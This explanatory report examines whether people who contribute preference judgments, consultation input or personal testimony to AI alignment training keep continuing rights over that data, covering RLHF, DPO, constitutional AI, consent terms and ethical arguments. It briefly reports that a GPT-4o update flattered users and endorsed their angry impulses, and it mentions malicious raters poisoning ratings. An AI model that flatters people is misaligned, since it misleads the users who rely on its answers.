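# Continuing Rights of People Who Contribute Moral and Preference Data to AI Alignment Training

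## What contributors supply and how it enters a model

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. It then continues any text, including harmful text, in the manner of its sources, so developers adjust it further until it answers questions and declines certain requests. Much of this second stage, called post-training, relies on people's judgments about which of two answers is better, whether an answer could hurt someone, and what matters morally when a person in distress asks for advice. Alignment is the wider effort to make AI systems behave as people intend and in line with their values. Contributors are the people whose judgments or personal accounts shape a model's behaviour in this way.

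A contributor usually hands over the data once, but the model trained on it may stay in use for years. A continuing right is a claim that the contributor can still exercise after the handover, such as a right to withdraw the data or to vote on what the developer does with it next. Whether contributors should have such rights is a moral and legal question, but what the rights could achieve depends on where in the system a contributor's judgment goes and in what form it remains there.

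### Who contributes

An annotator is a person, usually paid, who rates, ranks or labels model outputs. Anthropic writes in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. Annotators therefore often work through a vendor rather than directly with the developer. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a contract of about $500,000 is small, and that the vendor may deliver the data in weekly batches over six weeks.

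Some developers also consult the public. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree. They ranked four candidate answers to each prompt, explained their rankings and wrote their own criteria. OpenAI used the results to propose changes to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

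Ordinary users contribute preference data when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a model's answers. In April 2025 OpenAI added a training signal from these clicks when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the clicks, which can favour agreeable answers, were partly to blame, and the company restored the earlier version within days. No single click mattered, but together they helped change how the model behaved.

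A testimony donor gives a first-person account of an experience, a harm or a moral choice, for use in training a model or writing its rules. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes an early trial of this kind, called Moral Graph Elicitation. The researchers recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three difficult questions a user might ask a chatbot, including a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion, and then discussed with an interviewing chatbot what a good reply should take into account. When a participant got stuck, the chatbot could ask for a personal story about a time they had lived by the value in question. Using a language model to search the transcripts, the researchers found 60 conversations in which participants said they had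 had an abortion or considered one.

### From a comparison to a changed model

The standard way to train on judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (González Barman, Lohse and de Regt, 2024), a philosophical paper that shares its main title with Lambert's book, lists labels, choices between two outputs, corrections and written explanations as forms of feedback. Choices are the most common form in practice. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the process into four steps: ranking outputs, aggregating the rankings, training a reward model and adjusting the language model.

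An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one, and the developer stores the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. These records, along with any reasons the annotator gave, are preference data. Some interfaces let the annotator rate how much better the chosen answer is, on a scale of up to eight points, but Lambert notes that developers still reduce the rating to a simple choice before training. He also points out that the chosen answer may not be good, since it only has to be better than the other one.

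When several people judge the same pair, the developer aggregates their verdicts. Majority rule removes the minority's verdicts from the training signal, whereas recording the percentage on each side preserves the disagreement. Coyne shows that the sensible choice depends on whether annotators stand in for the designers, supply evidence or hold some authority of their own.

Next the developer trains a reward model, a model that predicts how highly people would rate an output. It gives each answer a score, r, and a formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model, turns two scores into a probability:

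P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points gives about 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The effect of one comparison on the score gap is proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability that the reward model currently gives to the annotator's choice. A choice predicted at 0.05 therefore has nineteen times the effect of one predicted at 0.95. Unusual judgments change the model most when they are introduced, but are eventually outweighed if many other comparisons favor the opposite choice.

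*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) counts the Bradley-Terry model among the ideas that RLHF takes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The Bradley-Terry model assumes a single scale of quality behind everyone's choices. If two groups of annotators disagree because they hold different values, a standard reward model cannot represent that difference and produces a compromise score.

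In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them in place of the annotators, and an algorithm changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *Large Language Models* (2026) describes this sequence for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that used proximal policy optimisation as the algorithm. The adjusted language model, called the policy model, is the one that users talk to. Preferences are rarely the only influence at this stage. OpenAI says that it combines many reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and that the relative weight of the signals shapes the result.

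Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the language model from before this training. For each comparison, the procedure measures how much more probable the chosen answer has become relative to the frozen copy, does the same for the rejected answer, and changes the weights to widen the gap between the two. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) shows that this gap, multiplied by a constant that controls how far the model may drift from the copy, replaces r_A − r_B in the formula above. The policy model in effect serves as its own reward model, and the comparisons act on its weights directly.

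An annotator who supplies 2,000 of the 200,000 comparisons used to train a model contributes one per cent of the data. At the $1.30 per comparison that Banerjee and colleagues estimate, the developer would pay about $260,000 for the whole set and $2,600 for her part, plus the vendor's margin. Her influence on the model's behaviour could be much larger or smaller than one per cent. If she compares everyday answers on which nearly everyone agrees, a reward model trained without her comparisons would be much the same. But if she is the only annotator who reads Basque and she judges all the medical questions in that language, most of what the reward model learns about those questions comes from her.

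### Testimony and consultation results become written rules

Some contributors supply stories or opinions, such as a story about an abortion or a citizen's opinion that chatbots should be respectful, rather than comparisons between two outputs. Such material usually reaches a model through a text. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic developed, the developer writes a list of principles, and a language model uses the list to pick the better of two answers. Its picks then serve as preference data.

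Huang and colleagues filled such a list with public input. On Polis, an online platform where participants vote on one another's statements, 1,002 American adults submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The team removed duplicates, nonsense and anything that training could not bring about, which left 275 statements. The software sorted voters into two opinion groups, and the team ranked each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. This protects minorities, because a statement with full support in one group and 10 per cent in the other scores only 0.10. The effective cut-off was 0.723, so a statement endorsed by 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other (0.72) would just have missed it. The team then took the statements that met the cut-off, merged similar ones and reworded them all as instructions. For example, "AI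 should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

The resulting model showed less social bias than a matching model trained on Anthropic's own principles, in all nine categories of a standard test, and did about as well on language and mathematics. The public's rules evidently made some difference. But Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether a model follows a given principle, so a participant could find her sentence in the list and still not know whether it changed anything. Both models also learned helpfulness from ordinary human comparisons.

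In Moral Graph Elicitation, the text is a values card, a short list of what a person pays attention to when choosing by a certain value. Participants judged which of two cards was wiser in a given situation, with the help of GPT-4's stories about fictional people who moved from one value to the other. The researchers linked two cards wherever a majority agreed, producing a graph of 85 values and 100 links. "Informed Autonomy", the most common value in the 60 conversations about a participant's own experience of abortion, rose to the top when the researchers ranked cards by chains of endorsement, but slipped slightly under a simple vote count. The method seems able to give weight to testimony from experience, although this is one value in one trial.

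Klingefjord and colleagues stress that anyone can trace each winning value back to what individual participants said, whereas the influence of one RLHF comparison on one output is very opaque. This difference is real, but the traceability extends only to the graph. They left the training of a model to future work, and the options they sketch would have annotators or a language model rate answers against the cards. In a model trained on those ratings, a donor's story would affect outputs through the same weights as everyone else's judgments.

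In OpenAI's consultation, a researcher, or in a parallel version a reasoning model, read the participants' rankings and justifications and drafted changes to the Model Spec. After internal review, the company adopted some changes, postponed some and set others aside. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check the final proposals with the participants. The adopted wording can affect training, evaluation and governance, since OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as a shared framework for all three.

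### Where a contribution sits afterwards

By the time the annotator with 2,000 comparisons has been paid, her work exists in several places. The vendor and the developer hold the raw records, presumably with some identifier, since the vendor had to know whom to pay. Someone could still look up her rows in these records.

The records may also appear in a published dataset. Huang and colleagues released their participants' input in anonymised form, OpenAI posted its consultation data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and Klingefjord and colleagues printed one complete interview, also anonymised. Published judgments can be used to train models years later, as when Banerjee and colleagues trained new models for their 2026 experiments on comparisons that OpenAI had released in 2020 and Anthropic in 2022. But commercial preference data mostly stays private. Vendors' standard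 contracts often forbid publishing it, and as of 2026 Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released all its human preference data together with the methods used to collect it.

Each of the 200,000 comparisons slightly changed many weights in the reward model and the policy model, so neither model keeps the comparisons as separate rows. DPO has no separate reward model, so the comparisons change only the policy model's weights. A written rule is easier to read than weights, but it may blend the words of dozens of people with those of the staff who edited them.

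Finally, a contribution can influence later models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, states that the company generated training data for the model with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. An annotator whose judgments shaped GPT-5.4 may therefore have some influence on GPT-6 Astra, even if none of her own records were in its training data. Contributions to other companies' models can also have this effect, because OpenAI used third-party models as well.

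### How far developers still rely on people

AI-generated feedback has grown quickly, but developers still use human judgments, so a right over those judgments could still matter. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most providers depend heavily on RLHF and reveal little about how they do it. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists preference data used in reinforcement learning, chats on which users gave feedback, and synthetic data from other models. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra mentions data created by vendors and experienced professionals. Neither company says how much of its feedback comes from people, and Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

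Banerjee and colleagues put the cost of a human comparison at $1.30 and that of a synthetic one at one to two cents. In a synthetic comparison, one language model writes the conversation and the candidate answers, and another picks the winner. The team trained three open models of seven to eight billion parameters on each kind of data. At equal budgets, synthetic data did at least as well as human data. Human data beat the best synthetic result only on helpfulness, for two of the three models, and only when the team spent $13,000 on it, more than ten times the largest synthetic budget. On summarising, human data never matched the best synthetic result.

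These results deserve some caution because the models were small, a language model did the scoring (it agreed with human raters about as often as they agreed with each other), and the price of human work came from one older dataset. More importantly, the experiment covered helpfulness and summaries, not contested moral questions, where it matters most to know whether a machine's choice matches a person's. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines AI labels as biased whenever the probability that the AI judge prefers one answer differs from the probability that people would. A developer needs human labels to detect this bias.

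AI judges' rankings partly reflect earlier human judgments. OpenAI built a model to rank answers according to the Model Spec and acknowledges that earlier training on human preference data probably influenced how it interprets the rules. A developer could replace the next 2,000 comparisons from the annotator in the example with AI judgments for about $20, which leaves her little bargaining power over future work. But her past comparisons may keep influencing models through the AI judges that learned from them.

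### Five possible rights

A continuing right could take any of five forms, which do not stand or fall together.

1. A right to be informed would let the annotator learn which models and published datasets used her comparisons, and perhaps which later models learned from the outputs of those.
2. A right to withdraw would let her end permission for further use. At a minimum the developer would leave her 2,000 records out of all future training. A stronger version would reach models that already exist.
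3. A right to limit uses would let her permit some purposes and refuse others. She might accept a tutoring system and object to a military one, or allow training but not publication.
4. A right to share in decisions would give her a voice, directly or through representatives, when the developer rewrites the labelling instructions, changes the model's rules or sells the data on.
5. A right to share in benefits would entitle her to something beyond the original fee, such as a payment each time a developer reuses the data.

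Different contributors would probably want different items from this list. For someone who told a chatbot about her abortion, withdrawal and limits on use matter more than a royalty. People who took part in a consultation gave their time to influence the rules, so they would naturally ask for a share in decisions, starting with the chance to check that the final wording matches what they meant. A user who clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down once may only want to know that the click counted.

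The first three rights could in principle belong to one person acting alone. Shared decisions and shared benefits need a rule for dividing them among contributors, and any rule will favour some contributors over others. If votes were allocated by volume of data, the annotator would hold one per cent of the votes for the 200,000 comparisons, and a user who clicked once would hold almost none. One vote per person would give control to the users, who vastly outnumber everyone else.

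## Whether contributors have a claim to a continuing say

Dividing votes or royalties among contributors makes sense only if contributors have a claim to them. Whether they do depends partly on what a developer wants from people when it asks them to compare two answers.

### What a judgment is for

Coyne distinguishes three accounts of what annotators do: they extend the designers' own judgment, supply evidence, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. His paper does not discuss continuing rights, so any link between those rights and the three accounts is inferred.

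On the extension account, annotators apply the designers' views to cases that the designers have no time to judge themselves. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, answered annotators' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and marked down applicants who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. If the designers think such an annotator has judged a case wrongly, they can overrule her. Her judgments express the company's views, as a clerk's refund decisions express his firm's policy, and she seems to have no more claim over them afterwards than the clerk has over old refunds. The company owes her fair pay and decent conditions, but probably little else.

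On the evidence account, annotators tell the designers something they did not know, either a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or a community's opinion, such as whether a word is offensive. If a pharmacist approves an answer about a dose and later learns that the dose harms people with kidney disease, she has a reason to correct her judgment and the developer has a reason to want the correction. This suggests a right to correct or retract judgments, but only on grounds of accuracy. It would not let her retract a judgment she still believes just because she has come to dislike the company. The right also matters less for judgments about a community's opinion, where a new survey would be more useful than one person's change of mind. To honour the right, a developer would need to know who made each judgment and why. In *The Judgment Paradox*, Phan (2026) proposes a record format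 that keeps every annotator's verdict and reasons instead of a single consensus label, though he has not tested it.

On the authority account, annotators settle a question because of who they are, whether or not their answer is correct. Coyne thinks this account suits political controversies, such as whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election. He finds it implausible that a lone annotator has such authority, but thinks a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer accepts their authority. The group then acts as a "mini-legislature" whose decisions are more than advice.

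A continuing say would therefore belong to a representative body, not to each person who once sat on it. The comparison with legislatures also counts against letting individuals withdraw their input. A legislator who changes her mind cannot take back her vote on an act that has already passed, and although the legislature can amend the act, its members may have changed by then. So the authority account supports convening new panels at regular intervals rather than giving the first panel's members lasting control.

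Coyne argues that a developer cannot combine extension with authority, because choosing annotators who agree with the designers removes the independence that authority requires. He also warns that a developer might advertise public authority while keeping the decisions for itself, so that some of the blame for harmful answers appears to pass to the annotators. In OpenAI's consultation, staff decided which proposals to adopt, so in these terms it looks like gathering evidence. Participants could reasonably ask OpenAI to correct a misreading of their views, but they never had a binding vote to continue exercising.

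### Payment for work that keeps earning

Contributors might also have a claim because they did the work, whatever the designers intended. *Data Leverage* (2020) describes a school of thought that treats the data people generate as labour that deserves payment, rather than as "exhaust" from using technology. Annotators fit this description better than most, since they produce data on purpose and for a living. Policy Circle's *AI training data raises a worker ownership question* points out that a worker can receive a reasonable wage for the day and still get nothing from the revenue the data brings in later. *Worker-Owned Cooperative Models for Training Artificial Intelligence* proposes that workers earn part-ownership of the systems they train, and with it a long-term royalty from a tool that replaces their labour.

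The obvious objection to a continuing say is that paid work normally ends with payment. A bricklayer has no share in the rent of the house she helped build. The buyer also takes a risk that the worker does not, because an annotator paid $2,600 for 2,000 comparisons keeps the money even if the model fails. Appen, a large data-work company, took this view of ownership when it said, in a statement published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, that copyright in the delivered data belongs only to the end customer.

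AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, an investigation of the data-work platform Outlier, quotes a worker who reported receiving no pay. The remedy for unpaid wages is to pay them, so such cases don't support a royalty. A better argument for one is that some buyers use the work far more widely than the price reflected. Authors and musicians often receive further payments when someone reuses their work, so there is precedent for a sale that leaves the seller a share. Rättzén (2025), in *Bridging the Workers' Data Value Gap*, examines when workers' output becomes much more valuable as data than it was as ordinary work, and how earlier pay should count against a further claim.

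Karya, an Indian non-profit, already promises its workers royalties when a dataset is resold, on top of higher pay than is standard for data work. Policy Circle reports that the royalties are small and that commercial firms prefer to buy data outright. If a developer resold the 200,000 comparisons for $100,000 and set aside a tenth for contributors, the annotator's one per cent of that tenth would come to only $100. The proposal for worker ownership would also lower the upfront cost of training, presumably by paying workers less at the start, and someone with rent to pay may well prefer the upfront fee. The labour argument is a reasonable basis for offering workers a share when data is resold, but not for letting them withdraw the data or decide how a model behaves.

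### Control over one's convictions

Annotators who judge how a chatbot should answer a woman considering an abortion reveal some of their own beliefs. The model may keep reflecting those beliefs in many conversations, perhaps for years after the annotators have abandoned them. People normally have some control over who uses their bodies or private information and for what purpose, and their moral convictions seem at least as much their own.

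Medical ethics has the most developed debate on this kind of control, because almost all guidelines let research participants withdraw. *The ethics of biobanking* discusses stores of tissue samples and health data that many researchers use for purposes unknown at the time of donation. The paper accepts that donors have a moral right to control these uses, but argues that a biobank respects this right by asking at the start for permission that can't be withdrawn later. Suppose someone lends a friend a car to visit a sick relative on Sunday, and the friend therefore makes no other travel plans. The lender has promised not to change her mind, and she exercised her control over the car by making that promise. By the same reasoning, an annotator can sell her judgments permanently, and a rule against such sales would restrict her freedom.

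Schaefer and Wertheimer (2010), in *The Right to Withdraw from Research*, reject the idea that consent must continue at every moment. If it had to, a furniture maker who agreed to deliver 500 beds by 1 June could not be held to a penalty for late delivery, and contracts in general would not work. They base the right to withdraw on five practical reasons instead. Researchers know more than participants, and participants cannot foresee how burdensome a study will be. Researchers can recruit spare participants, but a participant cannot spread her risk. The body deserves special protection, and the public trusts research more if people can leave it.

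Most of these reasons protect people who still have something to undergo, and an annotator has nothing left to undergo once the developer has her records. Schaefer and Wertheimer find the case for penalty-free withdrawal weak when treatment is over and participants only have questionnaires left to complete. But two of their reasons do apply to annotators: the developer knows far more than the annotator about what the data is for, and the annotator can hardly foresee every later use.

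The case for treating permission as permanent depends on how well informed it was. The biobank argument assumes that donors consent to certain kinds of research by certain kinds of researchers, and that they keep a general right to withdraw from future studies. An annotator who gives up all control to a client whose name she does not know has neither protection. Her agreement does little to make up for this. Schaefer and Wertheimer observe that a minimum wage would be useless if workers could waive it, because employers would make the waiver a condition of the job. They leave open whether the right to withdraw should work the same way, and the philosopher Chwang argues that research participants may sometimes waive that right. But annotators who take tasks from a platform probably have no more room to negotiate than research participants do. Autonomy therefore supports clear disclosure and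 a general right to stop future use. The case for extending that right to finished models is weaker, because developers and users have already relied on the permission.

### Judgments that may not be preferences

The autonomy argument assumes that the annotator believed what she recorded. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this is often untrue. Survey researchers have found since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that their answers vary with question wording and order. To test for this in alignment data, the team used two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people score model answers or the harmfulness of prompts on a roughly 100-point scale. A program picked out pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and the team called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed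 by at least 15 points.

In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20 per cent) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms 240 of 673 (36 per cent) were. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56 per cent of her own pairs in PRISM and 37 per cent in PluriHarms. The gap between 20 and 56 per cent suggests that PRISM annotators with many pairs were much more consistent than those with few, so the 56 per cent figure may be based on very little data per person.

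One PRISM annotator scored the same exchange, a greeting followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A PluriHarms annotator gave the maximum harm score to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and zero to a reworded version of the same request. The team examined 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt and answer were identical but the scores differed. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, where the content gave no basis for a preference, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. They classed another four as measurement artefacts, such as careless reading, and one as a genuine but unsettled view. These shares describe only cases already selected for inconsistency. When PluriHarms annotators scored differently worded prompts with the same meaning, 71 per cent of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other.

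In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators also rated content as more harmful, by 13 points on average. When the team removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce better models.

The autonomy argument has little force for records like these, because someone who scored a greeting at 10, 50 and 100 can hardly complain that a developer took over her convictions. But the annotator who scored the reactor request at zero would presumably want to change that score, and the developer should want the same, so the findings strengthen the case for correction. They also make it hard for a developer to justify refusing contributors a say because their answers are unreliable while telling the public that its model reflects human values.

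Ghafouri and colleagues studied scores, which limits how far their results apply to standard RLHF, where people choose between two answers. The researchers accept that choosing is sometimes a more direct task, and they expect people to have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better. Their doubts are greatest about contested moral questions, where contributors would most want a say. Most of the inconsistent answers to value-laden content were constructed preferences, which still carry some information about what a person cares about. Before training begins, a developer could let annotators review their earlier verdicts on contested questions and confirm or revise them. This would probably do more for accuracy and autonomy than a right to withdraw years later.

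### Uses the contributor rejects

A person may be happy to sell her judgments and still refuse to help with something she considers wrong. Data workers have been in this position several times. The Intercept (2019) reported that crowd workers, on sites that pay as little as a dollar an hour, had unknowingly helped build the Pentagon's drone capability through Project Maven, an AI programme for Air Force analysts. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) found that workers on the platform Toloka were supplying data to two Russian facial recognition companies. One task was to draw boxes around human bodies in a security camera image of a girls' dance class.

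In the most detailed case, the Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026) reports that Appen held military contracts worth $17 million between 2005 and 2020, mostly for language data, and did not tell its gig workers that they might be working for the US military. Two of the contracts mention Somali. One worker, who had left Somalia as a child, transcribed Somali recordings from a refugee camp in Kenya and wondered with his friends what they were for. The reporters could not establish whether his tasks were connected to the military contracts. Such secrecy is common, since workers often have to sign a non-disclosure agreement when they accept a task, as Tech Policy Press notes.

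None of these cases involved preference data. Claude is the closest known case that does. Fortune (2026) reported that it was one of the few language models approved for the Defense Department's classified networks. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the military reportedly used it in the January 2026 attack on Venezuela and the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic trains Claude partly on human preferences, so people who once compared answers about recipes or homework may have helped shape a model that the military used in an attack.

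A defender of current practice can reply that people are not complicit in uses of their data that they neither knew about nor could prevent. A contributor's comparison of two recipes makes no specific contribution to a military operation, and removing it would not have stopped one. A right to withdraw might even create the responsibility it is meant to relieve, because a person who could have withdrawn and did not would bear some blame for what followed.

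This reply is persuasive about blame, but people also care about what their work is for. Joan Kinyua, president of Kenya's Data Labellers Association, told the Appen reporters that workers who discover a purpose they reject keep blaming themselves, and she asked companies to disclose the client and the purpose. Disclosure before a task begins would let people refuse it. Employees can already do something similar by resigning. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that research engineer Sofia Liguori left the company over its current military contracts. Her resignation ended her future contributions but presumably gave her no right to take her past work with her. It would be odd to give an annotator more control over old comparisons than an engineer has over old code, unless the developer had promised that control.

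Such promises could make sense in principle. The Brennan Center describes how Anthropic asked the military to promise that it would not use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or to spy on Americans. The company wanted a say in how its product was used after delivery, just as a contributor who sets conditions wants a say in how her judgments are used. The main differences are that Anthropic has bargaining power and supplies one whole model, whereas thousands of contributors might each set different conditions for the same model. Conditions based on a few broad categories, such as military use or surveillance, would be more workable than individual terms. Complicity is thus a good reason to give contributors a right to be informed and a right to limit uses in advance, but a weaker reason to let them withdraw their contributions afterward.

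### Contributors and everyone else

Contributors might also claim a say on the democratic principle that people affected by a model's rules should have some influence over them. But this principle covers far more people than the contributors. A patient whose doctor relies on a model has more at stake in its medical answers than an annotator who compared a few of them and never used the model. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) raise this difficulty in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* when they ask whether everyone is a stakeholder in a public-facing AI system.

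A stakeholder can be defined widely, as anyone who can affect an organisation's purpose or be affected by it, or narrowly, as someone without whose support the organisation would not exist. The wide definition includes nearly everybody. Contributors as a group come close to meeting the narrow one, because RLHF needs human judgments, but a single annotator does not, because the developer can usually replace her. This gives contributors a reason to bargain together over how a developer treats them, but it does not show that their opinions about abortion or elections should count for more than those of other citizens.

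Ajmani and colleagues describe participation as a ladder on which people must first be informed, then consent, and only then gain agency, the capacity to shape the outcome. They built it from earlier theory and used it to interpret interviews with 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers. The first two steps fit contributors well, since a developer can inform them about their own data and ask for their consent. Agency over the model's behaviour is harder to reserve for them because the wider public has an equal claim to it, which is why Coyne asks for a representative sample.

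The same problem makes a contributor's veto risky. Suppose 1,000 representative people vote on whether a model should give direct advice on a contested question, and 550 say yes. If 101 of those 550 later withdraw their answers, the result becomes 450 to 449 against. About a tenth of the panel would have changed a rule for millions of users without persuading anyone. People who withdraw are also unlikely to be a random sample, since they may belong to one campaign or share one grievance. In PluriHarms, 18.6 per cent of verdicts flipped, which shows how much the make-up of a pool can matter when the people who leave differ from those who stay. González Barman and colleagues mention that malicious evaluators can insert harmful ratings, and a coordinated withdrawal could distort the data in a similar way by removing answers.

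But developers, who are also a small and unrepresentative group, already decide whose judgments count when they recruit or filter annotators. The objection is also much stronger against some versions of the right than others. The danger is real if 101 people can reverse a rule at once. But if the developer only leaves their answers out of the next round of training and recruits similar people to replace them, the balance of opinion can stay roughly the same, although replacements may be hard to find and gaps could bias the model. A cooperative or a citizens' assembly could also decide for the group. None of these arrangements gives an individual power over the rule, and if the democratic argument is right, no individual should have it.

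### Whether testimony donors have a stronger claim

A woman might tell a developer about her abortion so that its chatbot will treat others in her situation with more care. She may receive no payment, her story may identify her, and she gives it for a stated purpose. Each of these facts seems to give her a stronger claim to a continuing say than an annotator has, but some matter more than others.

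A gift can be as final as a sale, so the lack of payment matters less than it may seem. Schaefer and Wertheimer reject the idea that people may always abandon what they volunteered to do. Someone who offers to help a friend move a bureau should not let go halfway down the stairs. But the lack of payment does make the purpose more important. The annotator got $2,600 for her work, whereas the donor got only the assurance that her story would help people like her, which she loses if the developer uses her story to train a debt-collection bot.

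A separate reason to give the donor a continuing say is that she may be identifiable from her story. A relative may recognise her from a date, a clinic and a family quarrel even if the developer has deleted her name. *The ethics of biobanking* holds that permission to use personal information for one purpose does not extend to others. It gives the example of a patient who gives blood for a diagnosis, which does not mean she agrees to its use in a work of art. Several of the reasons for letting research participants withdraw also apply more strongly to the donor than to the annotator. She cannot foresee who will read her story in ten years or what they will do with it, and a single disclosure could harm her in a way that misranking a recipe could not harm an annotator. Future donors may also stay away if they hear that a developer refused to delete a story like hers.

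Even in medicine, though, it is unclear how far the right to withdraw should reach. *The right to withdraw consent to research on biobank samples* (2005) found no explicit arguments in ethics guidelines for extending that right from people to their stored samples. Stem cells are a particularly close comparison. *Reconceptualizing the right to withdraw in stem cell research* (2026) explains that a donated cell line can grow indefinitely, spread around the world and turn into many derivatives, which makes withdrawal hard to apply. A contributor's story can likewise become a values card, then a set of ratings and finally a small change in a model's weights. Her claim is strongest over the story itself, because strangers could still recognise her in it. She has little claim to a general rule drawn from it, such as respecting informed choices, because hundreds of other people may also have endorsed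 that rule.

Annotators sometimes give testimony too. If an annotator explains why she preferred one answer by describing her own miscarriage, that explanation deserves the same protection as a donated story, even though her other 1,999 comparisons do not.

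## What contributors agree to today

What annotators and testimony donors can demand after handing over their data depends mostly on the terms they accepted beforehand, regardless of what they deserve. Paid annotators usually give up the most rights.

### Paid annotation

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, requesters (clients) pay workers for small online tasks. The site closed to new customers on 30 July 2026, but existing users can continue to use it. Under the site's *Participation Agreement*, whatever a worker produces is a "work made for hire", a US copyright term for work that belongs to the client from the start. The worker also waives moral rights, such as the right to be named as author. If a country's law does not recognise this arrangement, a fallback clause transfers everything to the requester without further pay.

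Under the agreement, ownership passes when the worker performs the task, not when she is paid. A requester may reject a task for good cause and not pay for it. Under this wording, a requester who rejected 200 of the annotator's 2,000 comparisons would pay her $260 less and still own all 2,000. Amazon may also keep the finished work and use it to improve its own machine-learning products. Copyright probably does not protect a bare choice of one answer over another, so the clauses matter more for the reasons she writes down. They leave her little room to contest later use of her choices or her reasons.

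Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, has similar terms, according to Martisiute's *Is Outlier AI a Scam?*, an article on the blog of a company that sells data removal. Under these terms, contributions automatically become Outlier's property. Where the law prevents this, the worker instead grants Outlier a permanent, irrevocable, worldwide licence.

Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which covers Outlier, looks more generous. Depending on where they live, contributors may be able to see, correct or delete their personal information, or object to its use. They may also withdraw any consent they have given. But consent is not among the legal grounds the policy lists for using personal information in Europe. Scale relies on its contract with the worker, on legal duties and on its own "legitimate interest", which includes improving its customers' products. If an Outlier worker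 in Madrid withdrew her consent, Scale would therefore still have its stated legal grounds for all the listed purposes. European law may give her other options.

Deletion by the platform may also come too late, because Scale can pass task content to its customers. Mercor, which recruits professionals for AI projects, warns that deleting an account does not remove data from companies that have already seen it. That warning concerns CVs and interviews, but clients also receive completed tasks. The documents Mercor keeps on file for its contractors include an agreement assigning their inventions.

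Developers, too, sometimes face limits on how they can use the preference data they buy. Interconnects' *Challenges operationalizing responsible AI in open RLHF research*, a first-hand account of work at Hugging Face, describes how the company bought preference data that it meant to publish, then spent many hours negotiating with the vendors for permission. Some of the data was never released. Vendors currently set these limits to protect their business, but the same contracts could include a worker's conditions, such as no military use.

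### Public datasets and consultations

PRISM, the dataset in which Ghafouri and colleagues found many inconsistent scores, began as academic research, and its procedure was quite different. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific, a site that supplies study participants, to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each participant filled in a survey about their background and values, then talked to several of 21 language models and scored their answers. An ethics board approved both stages. The team checked that everyone was an adult, obtained informed consent, and paid £9 an hour, or about £10.50 for the average 70 minutes.

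Every rating in PRISM carries a pseudonymous ID that links it to the participant's profile. If a participant asked to withdraw, the researchers could find her records as long as they still knew which ID was hers. Prolific could not do this for her. According to its *Data protection and privacy*, participants may remove their personal data from the site at any time, but Prolific does not see their answers to outside studies. Each researcher is the controller of those answers, meaning the researcher decides why and how to use them. The PRISM team has published the dataset under a licence that lets anyone reuse participants' own words with credit. Anyone who had already downloaded it would still have the participant's answers after she withdrew.

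*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers for the OpenAssistant project wrote, rated and ranked messages for a dataset that they knew would be public. The project released the dataset under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and is irrevocable. Moderators could delete a single message or everything a volunteer had written. The project kept the deleted messages but left them out of the data it exported for training. It could use the same method to exclude the messages of a volunteer who wants no part in later releases.

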